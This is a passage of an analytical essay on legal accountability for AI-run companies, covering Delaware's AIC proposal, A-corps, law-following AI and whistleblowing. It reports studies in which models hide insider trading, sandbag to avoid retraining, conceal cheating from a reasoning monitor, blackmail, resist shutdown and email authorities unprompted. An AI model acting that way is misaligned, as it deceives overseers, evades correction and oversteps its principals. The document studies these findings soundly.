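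If the member is an LLC, there may be no human directors. The Delaware General Assembly draft bars an AIC from being the member of another and dissolves any AIC that has no member, so two AICs could not own each other as Bayern's two LLCs do. But the draft does not expressly prevent an LLC without human members from owning an AIC. The committee could refuse such an applicant, and surely should, but the protection would then depend on the officials' judgement rather than the statute.

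### The dispute over the liability shield

The sponsors say they are creating responsibility, not removing it. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that legal identity gives victims a defined party to claim damages from, and that businesses run by AI will move offshore if no American state admits them. Nay founded Norm AI, which encodes law into AI systems and leads the state's partnership with industry on the project. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's committee on the sandbox, told Spotlight Delaware that no party is now clearly accountable when an AI agent's transaction goes wrong.

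Callahan's claim is doubtful for the companies most likely to apply. A company that uses an AI agent in its own business is usually liable for what the agent does, as Air Canada was for its chatbot, and all its assets are available to pay claims. If the company moved the same agent into an AIC, victims might be able to reach only the AIC's capital. The draft would still give victims a new entity to sue where an anonymous program now trades alone.

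John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer and main drafter, compares the shield to that of any LLC. The comparison leaves out the clause that stops victims from arguing that an adequately funded AIC was merely the member's instrument. Owners of an ordinary LLC have no such guarantee. But an ordinary LLC doesn't usually have to keep a minimum amount of cash or ask its owners for more.

The duty to add money may explain why critics disagree about whether the liability shield is too strong or too weak. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts whether an AIC would give its owners the protection they want. Jenkins himself asks why anyone would want to protect them. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state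 wants to let AI set up and run*. Baker is more likely to be right if the secretary of state sets the minimum capital low and courts read the duty narrowly. Lipton's doubt would be justified if courts enforced the duty as written.

Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia raised a broader objection in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, saying that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for handling harm AI-run companies might do, and that nobody yet knew whether the committee would keep dangerous businesses out. The draft supports his second point, since it excludes banking but otherwise allows any lawful purpose. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded that it could but said he did not think a company would do it.

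Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state wants to define who is liable, not shield anyone from liability. Callahan answered worries about AI agents escaping from test environments by comparing the legal sandbox to a fire code and a sealed computer system to a firewall. He said nobody proposes scrapping the code when a fire gets through a wall. He is right that the two differ, but the legal sandbox relies on the member being able to terminate the agent, and the member might not be able to control an agent that had escaped its computer system.

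Delaware also has a financial interest in the result. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company would be a huge benefit to the budget. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. If AICs became popular, the state would have a reason to be lenient with them, as the Treasury had with the East India Company.

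### Congress takes an interest

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, began investigating the plan in October 2026. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he feared the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless conduct. He also suspected "regulatory capture", in which hidden interests shape the rules to shut out competitors. He set a deadline of 9 November for documents going back to January 2025, including officials' conversations with AI chatbots. Asked about its role, Richards, Layton & Finger, the firm where Zeberkiewicz works, said that practising lawyers have always helped to write Delaware's company statutes.

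Comer's inquiry may not last. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, and gain the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Delaware's legislature returns the same month, and Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) expects it to take up the bill then.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A federal law could matter more than anything Delaware decides, because Delaware can exempt an AIC only from Delaware's rules. If Congress made a named person liable for an AI agent's acts, no state charter could remove that liability.

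### Can one person supervise an AI manager?

Even if a legislature closed every gap in the Delaware draft and made Ruth personally answerable for Mill Lane's AI, she would still have to notice when it was about to break the law. If the AI makes 2,000 decisions a day and she needs three minutes to check each one, she can check 160 in eight hours, or 8% of them.

If 1% of the decisions are unlawful and she picks her 160 at random, she has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰) of seeing at least one of them. She would probably discover a repeated violation, such as underpaying staff, within a day or two. But if the AI makes only one unlawful decision that day, she has only an 8% chance of seeing it. Random checks are therefore a reasonable defence against repeated violations but a poor one against a single serious crime.

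The calculation also assumes that Ruth recognises every unlawful decision she sees. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested something similar in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, each with a suggestion that they said came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%. If Ruth misses half of the unlawful decisions she looks at, her chance of catching the bad habit in a day falls from 80% to about 55%.

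Human reviewers may also spend less than three minutes on each decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system helped doctors get paid faster. The doctors were qualified and their names were on the decisions, but at that speed they could not have checked the software's work.

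Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the supervision the policies require. He argues that the policies can make matters worse by reassuring the public about systems that nobody is really checking and by letting agencies and suppliers shift blame to the supervisor.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers, even though that person had little control over what happened.

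In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and inadequate supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame because she could have braked, but her job required her to keep watching a road where almost nothing went wrong, which people are bad at doing.

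### When the job is to take the blame

An owner might even prefer a supervisor who is unable to control the AI managers. Suppose a breach would earn the owner £1 million and give the supervisor, who is answerable for it, a one-in-four chance of prison. If she would pay £200,000 to stay out of prison, the risk is as bad for her as losing £50,000, so she should accept the job for any fee above that. The owner pays her £60,000 and keeps £940,000. Her fear of prison raises the cost of the breach slightly but does not prevent it, because she does not make the decision.

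A named human restrains an AI-managed company only if she can refuse on the company's behalf. She needs to be able to see its records, set limits that the AI cannot exceed without her approval, and switch the AI off without asking the owner. Limits are particularly useful when she cannot read every decision. If the AI needs her approval to sign any contract above £20,000 or dismiss anyone, she might have five decisions a day to consider and could give each an hour.

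The law would also have to judge her by what she could reasonably do. If she went to prison for every unlawful decision among 2,000 a day, only desperate people would take the job. The test that regulators applied to Abarca is fairer. Under it, they would judge her by whether she had chosen sensible limits, checked a proper sample and acted on warnings. Regulators could also refuse to approve people who plainly lack the skill or the independence, as they can in British banking, and cap the number of companies that one person may answer for, which would have ended the trade on Sark.

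Delaware's draft already contains much of what such a role needs. It requires full records, a power of audit, the ability to terminate the agent, and a human representative named by the member. If it also gave that representative the power to terminate the agent, and made her answerable for failing to use it when she should have, she could not claim under a rule like the one in *Park* that she had been powerless. With so much to lose, she might sometimes shut down a profitable business when nothing was wrong, and the owners would have to accept that risk.

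## The case for governing the AI manager itself, and whether it has anything to lose

The human who answers for an AI manager can switch it off only if she notices something wrong, and Ruth can check about 8% of what Mill Lane's AI decides in a day. Some scholars therefore want the law to govern the AI directly. One proposal would give the AI control of property that a court could take away, so that breaking the law would set back whatever the AI is trying to achieve. This relies on something like Ruth's fear of loss. Another proposal would build the AI to refuse illegal acts even when it could gain from them, which relies on something like her conscience.

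### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the difficulty of saying which AI did something. In its invented example, someone asks an AI agent to speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

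The law would need two kinds of identity for AIs. "Thin" identity links every act of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units, each with a consistent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough, because an owner can choose and instruct an AI carefully and still not foresee what it does. They argue that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse to punish only Walmart, since the employee knew the plan and could most easily have dropped it.

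Penalties also have to fall on the AI they are meant to deter. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, in a town that blames Anna whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty.

Arbel and colleagues propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company with its own legal personality that AIs run and humans own. The owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once publicly recorded, so Bayern's company without members would not qualify. The owners would supply the A-corp's first assets and would normally have limited liability. Arbel and colleagues rely on courts to pursue owners who put in too little. But courts may refuse, as *Walkovszky v. Carlton* showed, so a legislature would need to set a minimum contribution.

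The owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that proves an instruction comes from the A-corp. The manager could use it to spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It could also issue limited passes to other AIs, such as a pass to buy supplies for up to $100. A bank could check any signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Anything signed with a valid pass would count as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not argue in court that a subordinate AI had exceeded its orders.

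Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer dealing with registered A-corps, but they would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that act in public. Voluntary registration would leave gaps, because some people don't choose which AI they deal with, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and others, such as money launderers, would rather not know who is paying.

The argument that losing property would discipline the AI runs as follows:

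1. An AI needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal that takes time.
2. The A-corp owns those resources, so the AI that holds its key can do more when the A-corp is rich and nothing once it cannot pay for computing.
3. When the A-corp harms someone, a court takes part of its property.
4. The AI therefore avoids the harm if it expects to lose more than it gains.
5. For the same reason, it gives wide powers only to other AIs that it is confident share its goal. A-corps that choose badly waste their money and go out of business, so the survivors behave like single agents with consistent goals.

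These steps require only that the AI adjust its plans when costs change, not that it feel anything. Matthan's objection that an AI would feel nothing if a court seized the company's assets therefore does not apply to this proposal.

The fifth step is weaker than it looks. Competition removes A-corps that waste money, but it removes those that break the law only where enforcement already makes lawbreaking unprofitable. If a rival bakery's AI leaves its labelling machine broken for years and nobody finds out, the bakery saves £8,000 and can undercut Mill Lane.

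The second step assumes that the money stays in the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues concede that the human owner could take it all out as dividends and close the business. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. That would recreate the outside interests that make Ruth punishable, but few owners would want software with its own goals and access to the bank account. An AI hired for a one-day task would also have little reason to protect the A-corp's later budget.

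*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* defends penalties on AI by comparing them to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay claims when the owner is abroad or hidden. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, reply that such cases give a court power over property whose owner is missing but don't make the property responsible. They add that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question treats AI as an object. Selling the ship pays the victims on either view, but an arrest makes only the owners more careful. The comparison therefore supports seizing an AI's assets but doesn't show that this would deter the AI.

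### AI built to follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose the alternative of placing legal duties directly on AI agents. The agents would be loyal to the people they work for only within the law and would refuse illegal orders, unlike "AI henchmen", which would carry out any order. The proposal would begin with high-stakes uses such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier schemes required programmers to translate statutes into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read statutes in ordinary language.

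This approach could work where penalties are weakest. A law-following AI at Mill Lane would stop selling the bread once it knew the labels were wrong, even if the bakery was already bankrupt and nobody would ever find out. The AI would still have to know the law. Claudius was ready to sign an illegal contract for onions until a colleague told it about the 1958 Act, which suggests ignorance more than disobedience.

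A harder problem is that an owner who profits from crime has no reason to choose a law-following AI. Arbel and colleagues cite a freely available version of an OpenAI model from which users have removed most of the safeguards. A legislature would therefore have to say which AI systems may manage a company, and regulators would need a way to confirm that the company was using an approved one.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay combined the two approaches in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (Science, 2023). They argued that placing an AI inside a company gives courts a defined target for legal action. They also wanted developers to build legal knowledge into AI agents and train other AIs to check for compliance. Nay now works with Delaware on the AIC.

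Blycha and colleagues propose a registry in which AI agents would remain legal objects. Each agent would come with legal documents that software can read, and the registry would provide a way to cancel its authority. A system would also test each of the agent's acts against the law in force at that moment. This check would not depend wholly on how the developer had trained the AI, so it might catch an AI that was willing to break the law. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, and nobody yet knows how often such a system would misjudge an ordinary business decision.

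### Whether an AI could owe a manager's duties

Human managers owe their company loyalty and care, and shareholders may reasonably ask for the same from software. Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that nothing should run a business unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it to account. He thinks an AI might qualify, but only if it can be a legal person. The owners would then write the duties into a contract, monitor the AI, and keep certain decisions and the power to remove it for themselves. They would have a reason to monitor it if outsiders could sue them.

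Most of the accountability in this arrangement comes from the owners. If Ruth breaches her duty to Mill Lane, she may have to compensate the bakery out of her savings. An AI manager has no savings, and in an A-corp the only money it controls already belongs to the company, so the company would gain nothing by suing it. Rhee's contract would give the owners clear grounds for replacing the AI, but that helps only if the company has owners.

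### Milei's dilemma

All of these proposals except law-following design assume that an AI manager has something to lose. Harari says that prison means nothing to an AI, but also that bankruptcy would be like death to it. In a reply published by the Office of the President of Argentina, Milei asks him to choose between these claims. Milei argues that an AI that dreads bankruptcy as death has more at stake than a human executive who fears prison, so he expects it to stay strictly within the law. He doesn't state the alternative, that an AI that dreads nothing has no motive to cheat to survive.

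The first half holds for a healthy company. Suppose Mill Lane has a 95% chance of surviving the year if it obeys the law and an 85% chance if it breaks the law, because a court might close it. An AI that cares only about survival will obey. But suppose the bakery is nearly bankrupt. Honest accounts would give it a 10% chance of getting a loan and surviving, and false accounts would give it 60%, even allowing for the risk of discovery. The same AI will falsify the accounts. A larger fine would not change its choice, because discovery already means closure. Ruth, in the same position, might keep honest accounts because she would rather go bankrupt than go to prison.

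Harari's two claims are therefore compatible. An AI could respond to the threat of closure in ordinary times but ignore it in a crisis, when the company's creditors most need honest accounts.

The second half fails because a system can have a reason to survive without fearing death. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. Arbel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An AI told to maximise the bakery's profit has a reason to keep the bakery open, and to cheat if that is the best way to do so. It would treat a fine as one more cost, and a 1% chance of losing the bakery's £80,000 would not justify an £8,000 repair. Researchers have found that some models resist shutdown, but that does not show that they would obey the law to avoid it.

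Milei also points out that humans exploit loopholes and cheat, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. But Congress responded to Enron by threatening executives with prison, which has no effect on an AI.

He supports his optimism about AI-run companies with a story from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* in which voters suspect that an honest candidate is a robot, and he asks why they should not try one. Asimov's robots are trustworthy because their makers built them to obey fixed laws that forbid harming people, not because they fear punishment, so the story supports O'Keefe's proposal better than it supports relying on penalties.

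### Counterparts to prison, ruin and disgrace

Punishment has several purposes, and punishing an AI could achieve one even if it fails to achieve another. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* lists deterring others, satisfying people's wish for justice, taking a faulty AI out of use, and reforming it.

| Penalty | What it does to a human manager | Nearest counterpart for an AI | What the counterpart could do |
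|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Deters her, keeps her away from companies, and expresses blame | Retraining, or loss of access to computing, banks and customers | Change or stop the AI; deter it only if this would hinder its goal |
| Personal ruin | Deters her, limits what she can do next, and marks the wrong as serious | Loss of the resources the AI controls | Pay victims and limit what the AI can do; deter it if it plans ahead |
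| Disgrace | Deters her, costs her future posts, and expresses blame | A public record of what the AI did | Warn customers, insurers and regulators |

Restricting an AI's access to computing power could incapacitate it more completely than prison incapacitates a person, since an AI cannot act without computing power. The companies that supply AI models could check a register of sanctions before serving an agent, and other businesses could refuse to deal with it. The paper compares this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. To stop a sanctioned AI from returning under another name, the paper suggests recording which AI created which and putting new AIs on probation. These controls would be much weaker against a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

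Retraining can change the offender, which prison often fails to do. A single correction could also reach every business that uses the same model. But the Mill Lane bakery only rents its AI, so it could change the AI's instructions but not retrain it. A court that wanted retraining would need power over the developer, who might be in another country and might have done nothing wrong.

The paper's model for financial ruin is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner let a slave trade with and that capped the owner's losses. An AI agent could have a similar registered fund or insurance. The fund would compensate victims regardless of the AI's nature. Its effect on the AI's conduct would depend on the owner, because the AI loses nothing if the owner refills the fund after every fine. The East India Company reduced Hastings's losses in much the same way.

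Disgrace is the hardest penalty to replace. An AI manager's public record could be fuller than anything known about a human manager, and customers could act on it. But the record would affect the AI only through lost business, while Ruth would suffer from the contempt of people she knows. Blame also serves the victims. The paper cites an argument that punishing a machine can satisfy the human need for justice, but Mill Lane's injured customer would probably not feel that deleting some software settled the matter while the owners kept their profits. Blaming the AI could even protect the owners, which is the reverse of Elish's worry that the nearest human would take the blame for the machine.

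### Do AI agents respond to the risk of being caught?

Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which readers can change legal penalties and see how language models respond, but their article gives no figures from it. They also cite a 2025 study in which AI agents trained to trade shares began manipulating the market by pushing prices up and then selling, although nobody had asked them to.

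Few experiments have varied the risk of punishment. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a share trader at an invented firm that was doing badly. A colleague passed it a tip about a merger. Though it had been told that management disapproved of trading on inside information, it traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. It made the trade less often when the instructions described a greater risk of being caught.

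Claudia Biancotti, Carolina Camassa, Andrea Coletta and colleagues came closer to the case of an AI manager in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024). They asked several language models to play the chief executive of a financial firm and gave each the chance to pay the firm's debts with customers' money. The models differed widely in how willing they were to do this. Stricter regulation made misuse less likely and higher expected profits made it more likely, as economic theory predicts, but the size of these effects varied by model.

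These results suggest that penalties can influence an AI manager, which counts against Matthan's view that penalties would have no effect. The results do not show how large a penalty a legislature would need to set. The models lost nothing when they were caught, because the penalties existed only in the text they read. A model playing a human executive may also simply imitate what a human would do. Both experiments used models that are now old, and the differences between models in the second suggest that regulators would have to test each model separately.

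A threatened penalty can also lead an AI to hide its abilities. In *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when a good result had no bad consequences, but 34% when it had read in documents that its developers would respond to a high score by retraining it to remove some of its knowledge.

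Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar when they applied penalties during training, as described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it read the first model's written reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions. They then trained the first model with a penalty whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. It kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. Human managers also learn to keep incriminating plans out of their emails, but a training penalty can change what every copy of a model reveals.

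### Testing an AI before it gets the job

Supporters of AI managers can claim some advantages that no human candidate offers. Mill Lane's board could test an AI with 3,000 simulated bribes in an afternoon before hiring it, which it could not do with Ruth. It could also record everything the AI did at work and change its instructions after a mistake. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that an AI has no relatives or business partners to favour. It mentions Albania, whose government said in 2025 that it had put an AI agent in charge of public procurement to reduce corruption, though the paper accepts that AI systems have their own biases.

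Even a perfect test result leaves some risk. If the AI broke the law in none of the 3,000 trials, the board could be about 95% confident that its true rate of lawbreaking in such situations was below one in a thousand. If the AI made 2,000 decisions a day and each was as tempting as the trials, that would still allow up to two unlawful decisions a day. Most decisions are less tempting, so the real number would probably be far lower.

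The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way at work as in the trials, and there is evidence against that. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail an executive at an invented company. It did so in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was probably being tested. The researchers did not control which belief the model formed, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

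Models are also fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. If shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for humans.

The best evidence for law-following AI comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against deception before it acted. The share of tests in which it secretly broke the rules fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

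Human candidates behave well at interviews too, so employers keep watching them after hiring them. A regulator could likewise test an AI manager during its ordinary work, for example by having a fake supplier offer it a bribe. If the AI could not tell fake offers from real ones, it would have to treat every offer as a possible test. An AI with access to the company's bank records and correspondence might learn to tell them apart, so the regulator would have to keep making the tests more realistic.

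A more serious worry is that an AI could behave well for years and break the law only once it had enough money or power to get away with it. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would at least keep an AI's wealth where courts can see and seize it. They also think that an AI with a lawful way to gain resources has less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps would help stop one that did, because they profit from a stable legal order. These replies are reasonable for a small business such as a bakery, but less convincing for an A-corp so important that a government hesitates to close it, as Parliament hesitated with the East India Company.

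## Employees who refuse and employees who report

A regulator can test an AI manager only from time to time, but a company's staff see its managers' decisions every day. Ruth cannot sell mislabelled bread on her own, because a baker has to run the labelling machine and a driver has to deliver the loaves. The bookkeeper knows that nobody has paid for a repair. Each of them could refuse to take part, or could tell the board, a newspaper or the food inspector.

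An employee can refuse without help from a court or a regulator, but Ruth can often get round the refusal by asking somebody else. One employee is enough to make a report, however many others go along with Ruth, but the report achieves nothing unless somebody with authority believes it and acts on it.

### What it takes to refuse

An employee who refuses to break the law can be fired even when the law is clear. Michael Hauck, a deckhand in Texas, saw a notice on his boat that pumping the bilges into the water was illegal. He phoned the Coast Guard to check, then refused to pump them. He said that his employer, Sabine Pilot Service, fired him for refusing. Texas employers could dismiss staff for almost any reason, but in 1985 the state's Supreme Court made an exception for employees fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. The exception is narrow because an employer can usually find a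 second reason. Sabine Pilot said that Hauck had neglected other duties.

Refusals are most useful against a scheme that needs many people. Suppose Ruth needs six employees, and each has an 80% chance of going along with her whatever the others do. The chance that all six go along is only 26% (0.8⁶). If each also has a 10% chance of reporting her, there is a 47% chance that at least one will. These figures are too optimistic, because real employees influence one another and a manager can replace the ones who refuse, as the City of Glasgow Bank did. But they show why a manager with a small, loyal staff is harder to stop.

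### Who brings corporate fraud to light

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009; Journal of Finance, 2010), provides the best-known evidence on reporting. They started with 2,171 American shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. Removing small and foreign companies, dismissed cases and settlements below $3 million left 216 alleged frauds. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the disclosure.

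In about 30% of the cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases, but leaves out small groups that detected a few per cent of them.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases | What changes if AI replaces the company's managers and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | There are none left |
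| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | Little, but only companies with traded shares attract them |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | Little, but they rarely follow small companies |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% | They lose tips from staff |
| Journalists | 13% | They lose their sources inside the company |
| Auditors | 10.5% | They have records to examine but nobody to interview |
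| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets | 7% | It loses tips from staff |
| Shareholders | 3% | Little |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% | They have no former employees to call as witnesses |

Employees detected more of these frauds than any other group, and their true share may be higher. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the people they credited. They also gave credit strictly to whoever came first, which in the Enron case was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the executive most people remember as the whistleblower.

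The sample leaves out companies with less than $750 million in assets, where employees probably matter most. No analyst follows Mill Lane and no short seller can bet against it. If its staff say nothing, only a food inspector or a sick customer is likely to find out about the labels.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally become public. The estimate is based on what happened when Arthur Andersen collapsed and its clients had to find new auditors, who examined their accounts afresh.

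Reporting is also risky. In the 2009 study, 45% of the employees who reported a fraud hid their names. Among those who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out in some other way.

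### Paying people to report

The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, lets people who expose a fraud receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues used health care to test whether this reward matters, because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of health care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. By contrast, the researchers found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's legal protection for whistleblowers had made any difference.

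In 2010, Congress extended rewards to people who report financial misconduct. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. The year before, the SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. A single award of about $98 million made up much of that total.

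Such rewards seem to prevent some fraud as well as expose it. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that the SEC's programme newly exposed to informants with companies that similar state laws already covered. They estimated that the programme reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Jetson Leder-Luis found a larger effect for Medicare, the American health programme for older people. Lawsuits that recovered $1.9 billion saved Medicare almost $19 billion over five years by discouraging similar claims.

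An AI employee would have no use for a reward. A contractor or supplier with access to the company's records might still want one, but only if the company could pay a penalty. The SEC bases its awards on the money it collects. In 2025 it recognised one informant who had saved its staff much time, but paid nothing because it had collected nothing. Informants, like victims, therefore have little to gain financially from pursuing an AI-managed company whose founder keeps little money in it.

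### Dishonest orders to people and to AI

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI systems respond to a dishonest order. In one task, a participant saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting ten sixes paid best. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to report the rolls. They gave these instructions to 975 other people, who earned more if they obeyed, and to four language models.

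In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Again, some told a person or a model to lie for them.

Across the two tasks, people followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models followed about 95% of them in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. Both people and models nearly always followed instructions to be honest.

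Köbis and colleagues then added one of three warnings, either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The mildest reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness, another said that misreporting the die was dishonest, and the strictest forbade misreporting in any circumstances. Any of the warnings made GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly honest. In the die task, the other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the strictest warning came at the end of the request. Warnings in that position worked better in the tax task, except with Meta's Llama 3.3.

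A warning in the request is hard to rely on as a safeguard in an AI-managed company, because the owner who wants the cheating writes the request. Somebody else would have to add the warning automatically and foresee which offence to forbid.

AI can also make the person giving the order less honest. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they instead set a dial on a machine that reported for them, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. They could turn the dial towards profit without having to ask for a lie. Mill Lane's four neighbours would be in much the same position if they told an AI manager to maximise profit and asked nothing about labels.

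The human refusal rates that Köbis and colleagues found are probably higher than an employer would see. The stakes in the die task were at most 60 cents, and nobody risked a job by refusing. People also resist less when an authority figure is present. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 participants kept obeying an experimenter until they had given what they believed was the strongest electric shock on the machine.

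Their four models are also out of date. Anthropic runs a related test in which other AI systems try to get a new model to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July, records less cooperation than in any other model tested. Two months later, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to accept unproven claims of authorisation. A company whose AI staff refuse to commit crimes this year could lose that protection through a routine change of model.

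### AI agents that report wrongdoing

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported its users. In one simulation, the model helped manage information at a fictional drug company, with instructions to act boldly and follow its conscience. It found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the simulated user could step in, it emailed two American health authorities and copied in the SEC and the news organisation ProPublica.

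Anthropic thought such reports might be right in principle, but warned that they could go wrong if somebody gave the model incomplete or misleading evidence. It also said that earlier models had done this less readily. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* covered the angry reaction. Angry customers give developers a commercial reason to train the behaviour out.

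Independent tests soon found the same behavior in other models. The software developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench in 2025, which gives models similar evidence and a way to send emails. Models from several developers tried to alert the authorities, more often when their instructions told them to act boldly. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues staged a wider range of misconduct and found large differences between families of models. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when they had a complicated task or a detailed procedure to follow. Most office work comes with a task and a procedure, so AI staff may report less in practice than in dramatic tests.

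AI models also report things that are not wrong. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool that tests models automatically, found that some tried to expose companies for releasing clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which models manage a vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that the business had failed and decided to close it. When the simulation kept charging the ordinary fee of $2 a day, the model wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime.

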